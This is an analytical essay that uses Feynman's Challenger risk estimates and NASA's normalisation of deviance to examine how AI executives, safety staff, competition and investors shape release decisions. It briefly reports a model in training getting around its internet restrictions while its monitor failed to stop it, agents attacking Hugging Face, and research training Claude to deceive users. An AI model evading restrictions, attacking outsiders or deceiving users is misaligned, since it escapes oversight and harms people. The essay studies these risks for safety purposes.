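A chief executive can read the full test results, listen to the safety staff, and still think a release is much safer than the staff think it is. A clear example of such a gap comes from NASA, the American space agency. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

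If the chance of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per launch, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, compared with about one every three months if the chance were 1 in 100.

### How each side got its number

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought very careful inspection and choice of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

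NASA officials objected that Ullian had counted unmanned rockets. They wrote in 1985 that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement rather than numerical probabilities, but that doesn't explain why their judgement differed so much from their engineers'.

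Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's three main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

He based his own estimate on the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 of those failures in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that meant one such failure in 500 missions for each engine. Allowing for failures that the crew could survive, he saw no grounds for putting the risk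 to a mission below 1 in 500, even before counting the faults NASA knew about and had not fixed.

The engineers in the table disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Rocketdyne's engineers rated their own engine about 33 times safer than Marshall's engineers did, a bigger gap than the one between Rocketdyne and NASA management. People who build a machine may be optimistic about it whatever their rank. At an AI company, the staff who train a model could be in a similar position to Rocketdyne's engineers, while the safety team is more like the independent adviser.

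This was not a proper survey, and Feynman does not report how many people gave each figure. He also interviewed the engineers after the accident, when it was easier to give a high estimate. But hindsight could not have affected Ullian's count of old rockets, and the later record also supports the engineers. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

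Feynman suggested two reasons for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government to protect NASA's funding, in which case their private estimates may have been closer to the engineers'. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which he thought would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

### How damage came to seem normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost because the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its boosters let hot gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay because cold weather would stiffen the rubber. NASA managers challenged them, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail. Gas had damaged seals on earlier flights,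 but every crew had returned safely.

Officials had found that damage reassuring. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, while in an experiment a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers use a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads on a structure that is otherwise working as designed. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge under its normal load, the design has failed. The rings were not supposed to erode at all. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements used to fit it were twice as high as it predicted, so a ring predicted to erode by a third of its radius could easily have eroded by two-thirds.

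A Shuttle flight that lands safely with a damaged seal is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the design of a joint is dangerous. The joint's seal erodes on 30% of flights if the design is dangerous and on 5% if it is sound. When the seal erodes, the Shuttle is lost 10% of the time with the dangerous design and 1% of the time with the sound one. If a Shuttle lands safely with an eroded seal, the manager should raise the 10% to about 38%, because erosion is six times as likely with the dangerous design and survival is only slightly less likely (90% against 99%). A manager who notes only that the Shuttle landed safely would lower it to 9.7%.

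NASA's treatment of cracked turbine blades shows how a standard can weaken without anyone openly abandoning it. The original rule required two sample parts to each run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. When inspectors found cracks in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Keeping the factor of two would have meant a limit of less than 700 seconds. Officials defended the new limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, since half of that is 1,900 seconds, which is above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

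Officials could also argue that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that they might be right, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but he objected that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it. The same objection would apply to an AI company that raised the score that triggers a warning after one of its models reached it, even if the company had a sensible argument for the change.

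The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers as well as managers had accepted the damage flight after flight, mostly while following NASA's procedures. The engineers who objected the night before the launch therefore also had to argue against earlier decisions that engineers had supported.

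NASA's managers and engineers judged a risk differently again in January 2003, 17 years after the *Challenger* accident. A piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the Shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the Shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a repair problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board that investigated concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

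The Shuttle's flight software is an exception. One group wrote the software, and a separate group looked for faults in it, as a demanding customer would. They treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and found only about six in the whole history of the programme. Feynman saw no sign there of people gradually fooling themselves, although managers had recently suggested cutting the expensive tests. The programmers worked for the same agency and towards the same launch dates as everyone else. This suggests that managers' optimism is not enough to lower a standard if an organisation has a separate team look for faults and takes its findings seriously.

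### What a clean record can prove

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it should not have reassured managers much. At the engineers' estimate of a 1% risk per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was almost certain to do so. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

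The same arithmetic applies to any run of successes. If an organisation has made 20 launches without a disaster, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so even at that rate it would have had a 5% chance of such a run. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, it would need 299 successful launches in a row. A company that has released 20 AI models safely knows even less than this, because the calculation assumes that all the launches carry the same risk, and the next model is usually more capable than the last.

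Experience can make people too confident even if they reason sensibly about what they have seen. If 100 managers each oversaw 24 launches, and each launch had a 1% risk of disaster, about 79 of the managers would never see one. Those 79 could truthfully tell a worried engineer that their own methods had always worked.

### Why a manager's estimate might be lower

Nobody appears to have tested the following explanations inside an AI company. They come from writing about managers in general or from simple models, so they are guesses when applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

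Managers may see risk as something to control rather than a probability to estimate, as James March and Zur Shapira suggested in 1987. Suppose a researcher says that a model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm. An executive who expects staff to catch nine out of ten problems in time will think of this as 0.3%. If staff would catch only half, the risk is 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit used at the beginning of this reference. The researcher and the executive may therefore disagree about the staff rather than the model. Executives have some reason to see risk as controllable, since they can assign more engineers to a problem and a researcher usually can't. But an executive's estimate of how many problems staff will catch is a guess unless the company has measured it, for example by planting problems and counting how many they find.

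In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished between an inside view of a plan, based on its details, and an outside view, based on how similar plans have turned out. Ullian took the outside view when he counted 2,900 rockets. NASA officials took something closer to the inside view when they argued that the Shuttle was special because people flew on it.

The inside view tends to leave out whatever the planners have not thought of. Suppose a careful analysis of every known fault gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed a flaw that would destroy one flight in ten. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the original estimate. Taking an outside view is harder for an AI executive than it was for Ullian, because there is no list of 2,900 similar models. Someone has to decide whether to compare a new model with earlier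 chatbots, new technologies in general, or nothing at all.

Power may also make people give less weight to advice. In the earlier example, the executive estimated a risk of 0.5% and the researcher 3%, with a limit of 1%. If the executive combined the estimates using a geometric mean with equal weights, the result would be 1.2%, and the company would hold the model back. If the researcher's estimate got only 20% of the weight, the result would be 0.7%, and the company would release the model. The decision changes when the researcher's weight reaches about 39%. How much weight the researcher's estimate should get depends on how well each of them has judged such risks before, which they may not know.

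The way project leaders emerge can also make them more optimistic than their colleagues. A person who thinks a project is safe is more likely to propose it and argue for it, so an optimist can end up leading it even if nobody wants a reckless leader. Suppose that five people estimate a risk whose true value is 10%. Nobody is biased, but their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so about two-thirds fall within a factor of three of the truth. If the most optimistic person becomes the project leader, the leader's typical estimate will be about 2.6%.

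The same process works in reverse for safety teams. If the most pessimistic of the five joins the safety team, that person's typical estimate will be about 38%. The safety researcher's estimate would then be nearly fifteen times the leader's, even though all five began with the same evidence and were right on average. Neither estimate would be a good guide to the true risk, and the company would do better to ask the other three.

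### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, made a related argument in his resignation essay, which *The Atlantic* published in October 2026. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped write the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* in The Indian Express.

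OpenAI's general method, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to put a system into use, look for problems and improve the safeguards in response. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026)). His examples included the attack on Hugging Face and the September incident in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not stop the model automatically, as it should have done. Robinson also noted that Anthropic had admitted disabling some of its own safeguards by mistake, so he did not see the problem as limited to one company.

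Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He blamed a culture that rewards confidence, and wrote that the situation requires a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence" (Mint). He may be right about how such people come to lead companies. Suppose half of all founders gamble boldly and succeed 20% of the time, while the other half are careful and succeed 5% of the time. Four out of five successful founders will then be bold, though most bold founders will have failed. The bold founders who succeeded may reasonably feel that boldness has served them well, and they won't often meet the ones who failed.

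Robinson's main argument is about mistakes that nobody can correct. He cited Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and has warned of an irreversible loss of control. If that could happen soon, Robinson argued, a company can't count on another chance to improve its safeguards after a serious failure.

A company can learn from each failure and still become more dangerous. Suppose the lessons OpenAI learns make each generation of models 10% less likely to fail than the last, but a failure does 50% more harm because the models are more capable. The expected harm then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 per generation and is about 4.5 times as high after five generations. To stop the expected harm from growing, OpenAI would have to cut the chance of failure by a third each generation. OpenAI could therefore be right that its safeguards were improving even if Robinson was right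 that the danger was growing.

Robinson called for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power, where several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also wanted new science to show that systems significantly more capable than today's will make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than a meltdown.

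The first change would be useful in some places. If an automatic shut-off fails one time in 20, and a second one fails independently at the same rate, both will fail together only one time in 400. But nuclear engineers understand how a pump or a valve fails better than anyone understands how a large AI model fails. Feynman noted that engineers usually test materials first, then parts, then the whole engine, but NASA had the Shuttle's main engine put together all at once, which made its faults hard to find and expensive to fix. Similarly, AI developers have to train a model before they can examine most of its behaviour. This is presumably why Robinson asked for new science as well as outside experts.

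Robinson's comparison has another weakness. As Tom's Hardware points out, aviation and nuclear power learnt much of what they know about safety from disasters, so the experts he wants to consult got their knowledge partly by trial and error. He could answer that AI companies should learn from those disasters instead of repeating them. His essay is also the opinion of one former employee. The phrase "guarantees periodic failures" is true of airlines too, so the comparison depends on how often failures happen and how bad they are, and for that he relied on a few recent incidents.

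OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, called the new attention to safety a huge cultural change for the whole industry (凤凰网, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, 2026). This partly supports Robinson, because a company only needs a huge cultural change if its old culture was not good enough.

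### What a company learns by releasing models

OpenAI's defence of its method depends on progress being gradual. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company argues that if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that releasing systems gives society time to adapt. If progress came in sudden jumps, developers might learn little about the next model from understanding the current one, and OpenAI's defence would be much weaker.

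OpenAI has some evidence that using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. In July 2026 it described a model trained for long tasks, which a limited number of people had been using inside the company. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task rather than single steps, and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as support for iterative deployment.

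The episode also supports caution. The company learnt these lessons from a small group of users whose access it could cut off, so it didn't need a public release to learn them. An executive could cite the episode to show that longer testing would have missed the problem, and a researcher to show that the tests weren't ready. A staged release would partly satisfy both.

Trial and error may work well for ordinary products, but with AI it can hurt outsiders who did not agree to take part, even during training and testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so delaying its launch would not have prevented the attack.

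Sam Altman still defended the general idea at a conference on 18 November. He called the incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, 凤凰网 reports. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because the company also uses tests, monitoring and outside evaluators. It is more plausible that tests alone will always miss something.

Altman thinks the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. He would refuse a bargain that ruled out large cyberattacks, fraud or misuse, because he expects the good to be far greater. But he does not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He has also said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI has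 not taken such a risk and would not (Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*).

That statement helps show where he disagrees with some of his staff. Marcus Williams, for example, reportedly estimates the risk at 70% without regulation or a slowdown. If both men mean what they say, they probably agree that a risk that high would be intolerable but disagree about how high the risk is. More evidence could therefore narrow their disagreement.

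Evidence has already changed Altman's views somewhat. He told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face attack surprised him and led to OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy. He had presumably thought such an attack unlikely, or had not thought about it, although two employees had warned that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly. In November he said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He can evidently recognise overconfidence in competitors, since he has also said it makes him nervous to hear that people at other companies think they have sufficiently solved alignment.

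OpenAI's policy has also moved closer to Robinson's position. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company's November proposal for common limits would require developers to prove their safeguards in advance, and the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A company that follows this rule can still learn from use below a threshold, but it can't cross one first and fix the problems afterwards.

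### When specialists overrate a danger

Specialists can also make mistakes, some of which are likely to make them too cautious. People who study one danger all day tend to find it important. Suppose five teams each study a different danger and ask for ten days of tests before a release, but the company has only 20 days. The manager has to refuse 30 of the 50 days requested. Each team may conclude that the manager underrates its danger, and all five could be wrong, because only the manager had to compare their requests.

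Specialists may also know little about a model's benefits. A researcher who studies how a model could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers may never meet the people who use it to protect hospitals. That researcher might estimate the risk correctly and still give bad advice about whether to release the model.

Blame can widen the gap further. Suppose a safety researcher would get 50 times as much blame for missing a disaster as for causing a needless delay. The researcher then has reason to object whenever the probability of disaster is above about 2%. A product manager who would get only five times as much blame for the disaster as for the delay has reason to object only above about 17%. If both believe the probability is 10%, the researcher will call the release dangerous and the manager will call it acceptable. The manager also has financial reasons to prefer a release, but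 the two would disagree even without those reasons.

Some of OpenAI's early caution now looks excessive. The company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. GPT-2 was far weaker than models that anyone can now download. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, the next model in the series, in June 2020. About two years later, it wrote that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most. This is the company's account of its own products, and holding back GPT-2 may have prevented some harm that nobody can observe. Still, the company's early fears were a poor guide to how people would misuse its models, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions about particular misuses, whether they are warnings or reassurances.

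A company could test whether its executives or its specialists judge risk better by asking both to regularly forecast small incidents, such as whether a model will get around a restriction in the next month. If the executives usually say 5% and the specialists 20%, and one side is right, it would take roughly 20 to 30 forecasts for the results to favour that side by 20 to 1. A forecaster's record on small incidents would give an executive a better reason to trust or discount their warnings than their job title, although a good record would not prove that they can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

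## How competition and investors change the risk a company accepts

An executive who fully trusts a researcher's forecasts might still release the model the researcher warned about. One reason is that the company bears only part of the harm it causes. The executive may also expect a competitor to release something just as dangerous if the company waits.

### Who pays for the harm

The release rule from the beginning of this reference compares the benefit of a release, *B*, with the probability of harm, *p*, times the loss, *L*. It counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company may count only the share *s* that it would bear itself, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. It then goes ahead if

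*B* > *p* × *s* × *L*

and its highest acceptable probability is *B*/(*sL*). With *B* = 1, *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.1, the limit rises from 1% to 10%.

The researcher in the earlier example estimated the risk at 3%. An executive who accepts that figure expects the company to gain 1 from the release and lose 0.3 on average, so the company should release the model if only its own money matters. But everyone together loses 3 on average for a benefit of 1. More tests or better summaries wouldn't change the decision, because the executive already believes the researcher.

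Companies also fail to collect some of the benefits they create, which lowers the risk they will accept. If the release is worth 4 to everyone and the company keeps only 1 of that, the limit for everyone together is 4%, and a 3% risk is worth taking after all. A company that kept a quarter of the benefit and bore a quarter of the loss would have the right limit. It is too willing to take risks only if its share of the loss is smaller than its share of the benefit. An executive who says AI helps millions of people who never pay for it is therefore making a relevant point, though it would take some numbers to know how much it matters.

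The value of *s* for a real AI company is unknown and depends partly on competitors. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful company would then pay part of the cost of a careless competitor's accident, and the competitor would avoid part of that cost.

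### Limited liability

Stricter laws could raise *s*, but no law can make a company pay more than it has. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but the victims of an accident generally can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in a company they don't run if one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

For a company with assets of 10 and a benefit of 1 from the release, the limits look like this:

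| Total loss | Most the company can pay | Limit for everyone together | Limit for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

The company is careful enough about small accidents, even though it considers only its own money. But the highest risk it will accept stays the same as the possible loss grows, so it is worst at judging the largest disasters, which worry safety researchers most.

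thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its public listing in November raised about $107 billion more, including a private sale (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, the two sums together would cover at most about a quarter of it.

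Such an accident might also wipe out a company worth $2 trillion, so shareholders could lose far more than the victims received. Anthropic's owners therefore have a strong reason to avoid any accident that would ruin the company. But once an accident is bad enough to do that, shareholders lose no more money if it is ten times worse. They and the executives would still suffer if the disaster reached them personally.

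### The race model

Competition can make companies take large risks even when each would suffer the full harm of a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this with a small mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *q*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *q* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*.

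A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for rivalry. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, don't know their own or each other's capability. If both choose complete safety, no disaster happens, each wins half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.82, it wins about 66% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.66 × 0.82 ≈ 0.54. The other team, still completely safe, now has an expected payoff of only 0.34, so it has a reason to cut its own safety too.

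They stop when neither can gain from another small cut, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *qe* more than losing, so the team gains *εqe*/*µ*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/2. The gain equals the cost when

*q* = *µ*/(2*e*)

which is 0.5 here. The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each team expects 0.25, half of what it would get if both were completely safe. Neither team has misjudged anything. Both know that the risk is 50% and both dislike it, but a team that became a little safer on its own would do worse.

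With *n* teams, the safety level is *µ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
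| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less rivalry makes the race safer in every row of the table. More teams make it more dangerous here, but they can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

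Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety to catch up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety only as far as it must to stay ahead of the next team, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.2.

With the same numbers, a team would also benefit from promising to stay completely safe whatever its rival does, a case that Armstrong and his co-authors do not work out. Its expected payoff would be 0.34, compared with 0.25 if both teams cut corners. The rival would cut its safety only to 0.82, because a team that already wins two races in three has more to lose from an accident. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%. But the promise has to be binding, because once the rival has settled at 0.82, the safe team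 could raise its own payoff to 0.43 by cutting its safety to 0.70. A rival that expected this would not have stopped at 0.82.

### What the model leaves out

Real AI companies release models every few months rather than running one race with one winner, so a company that falls behind in spring can lead by autumn, and it can learn from a near miss in between. They can also see quite a lot of each other's progress. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A company can now test a competitor's model on the day it comes out, which looks more like the bottom row of the table.

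Safety doesn't always slow a company down. A hospital or a bank may pay more for a model that rarely behaves unexpectedly, and Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company admitted in the same document that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

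The risk a company accepts depends heavily on who would suffer from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts all teams equally in Armstrong's model, because every team's payoff is zero. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers are slower and pay an extra cost, but only unsafe developers risk an accident to themselves. An executive who worries about a lawsuit over a faulty product is closer to this second model, while one who worries about an irreversible loss of control is closer to Armstrong's.

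It seems natural to expect that a big enough disaster would frighten everyone into slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues against this. In its model, when the winner gains a large advantage and all players share the disaster, they race however large the disaster is. The release rule gives a rough idea of why. Let *r* be the chance that a competitor will cause the same disaster anyway if the company holds back. The company then prevents only 1 − *r* of the harm by waiting, and its limit becomes

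*B*/((1 − *r*)*sL*)

Even a company that bears the whole loss (*s* = 1) would accept a risk of up to 10% if *r* were 0.9. If *r* were 1, it would accept any risk, because it would believe that refusing prevented nothing.

That makes *r* one of the most important numbers in the argument, though it is only a guess about other people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about governments, argues that the case for racing assumes, among other things, that someone else is racing or soon will be. It also argues that this case has severe problems even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview. Two companies that each put *r* at 0.9 may both be right, but only because the other believes it too. An agreement that both could check would lower *r* for each of them, even if neither changed its mind about the danger.

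### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival in 2021, which added to the competition. Their defence, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explained in 2023, is that a company has to build advanced models to lead on safety, because theory alone isn't enough. For example, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of its model Claude to deceive users and tested whether standard training methods would remove the deception. This research would be much harder for a company without good models of its own.

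A careful company can lower the risk of disaster if it replaces a careless one, but may raise it if it joins the race as an extra competitor. If the existing developers have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a newcomer with a 10% chance wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the newcomer makes the others hurry, so that their risk rises above 30%, the overall risk is higher than the original 20%.

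Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. After it published its safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own, and lawmakers in California and New York later required such frameworks by law. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise critical review, thezvi counts this as an important success. But Anthropic's models have also given its competitors something to beat, and nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without them.

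### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained something like the binding promise described above. According to GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and the protections it would need at each level to keep the risk acceptable, and it committed to pause development if it didn't have those protections. The promise applied to training as well as release.

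On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without this commitment. The company now separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. It promises to publish Risk Reports, a roadmap for its safety work and, in some cases, an outside review of the reports. The policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which was still there after four revisions between April and July (Anthropic). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

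Anthropic said it had hoped for a consensus on the risks, which the industry never reached. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes.

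This is an argument about *r*. A company that expects its competitors to continue even if it pauses will think that pausing would prevent little harm and greatly reduce its influence. The argument can hold even if no one at Anthropic thinks AI is safer than before. A researcher and the executives there could agree that the risk is 20%, and the executives could still decide to continue under the new policy.

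The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The company presumably hoped then that others would follow its example or that governments would step in, and it later had to admit that neither had happened as much as it wanted. A promise to pause is also most valuable when keeping it would hurt the business. If a company drops the promise because competition has become fierce, it does so when other people might have relied on it.

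thezvi complains that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. His complaint is partly about trust. Outsiders could check whether the company had paused after reaching a threshold without the required protections. It is much harder to check whether it sincerely believed that the benefits of continuing were greater than the risks.

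In the race model, when every company knows everyone's capability, the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. A rule of pausing only with a significant lead is similar. It is better than never pausing, but it gives no protection when two companies are level, which is when both are most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic has still delayed training since it dropped the promise. It disclosed in its listing documents that it had postponed the initial training of a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the same stage of training for its next frontier model would not begin until January, at least six weeks later than planned (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026)). He cited the model's safety as well as its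 security, and the company moved technical staff to work on both.

These delays are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pause without a binding promise, but they don't show that it would pause when it was behind its competitors. In early November thezvi considered Anthropic's latest model clearly the best available, so the company could delay more easily than one in second place. In September, just after OpenAI released Astra, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter its competitor's momentum. Anthropic released a model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

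Two episodes can't establish a pattern, and a new release isn't necessarily dangerous. Preventing theft also protects Anthropic's business, so a company with no interest in other people's safety might have accepted part of the delay. A better test would be how Anthropic responds if it finds a serious safety problem while behind its competitors.

### Why investors may want more risk

Limited liability leads investors to judge a gamble differently from the people who might suffer if it fails. Imagine that a cautious plan turns every $100 of an investor's money into $120 for certain. A faster plan has a 90% chance of turning it into $150 and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that leaves the shares worthless. The faster plan is worth $135 on average, so the investor should prefer it. If the disaster would also do $1,000 of damage to other people for every $100 invested, the faster plan costs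 those people $100 on average, while the investor gains an average of $15 over the cautious plan.

Most investors also spread their money across many companies. A founder with nearly all her wealth in one company would hate a 10% chance of ruin. A pension fund with 1% of its money in that company would lose only that 1% if the company failed, and might do well on average by owning fifty companies that take the same gamble.

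Owning shares in many companies can also make an investor more cautious, because a large cyberattack would hurt the other companies in the portfolio. If an attack caused a total loss of 100, perhaps 10 would fall on the AI company's shareholders, 30 on other listed companies and 60 on everyone else. For a benefit of 1, an investor who owned only the AI company would accept up to a 10% risk of that loss, while one who owned the same fraction of every listed company would accept only 2.5%. Index funds come close to the second position, and Khaleej Times cites an estimate that they would buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026. But these funds don't choose companies on merit, and they can't easily sell one that their managers think is too reckless.

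Some investors gain from an AI company's spending as well as from its profits. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together put $26 billion into Anthropic around the time of its listing. They all supply chips or computing power to AI companies. If Anthropic delayed a large training run, some of them might lose sales before the delay affected the value of their shares in Anthropic.

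Computing contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic than any shareholder does. The company has to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That averages $45–64 billion a year, though the payments may start low and rise later. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so at that rate the average cloud bill would take at least two-thirds of its revenue. Anthropic warned that these costs are mostly fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could strain its finances (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

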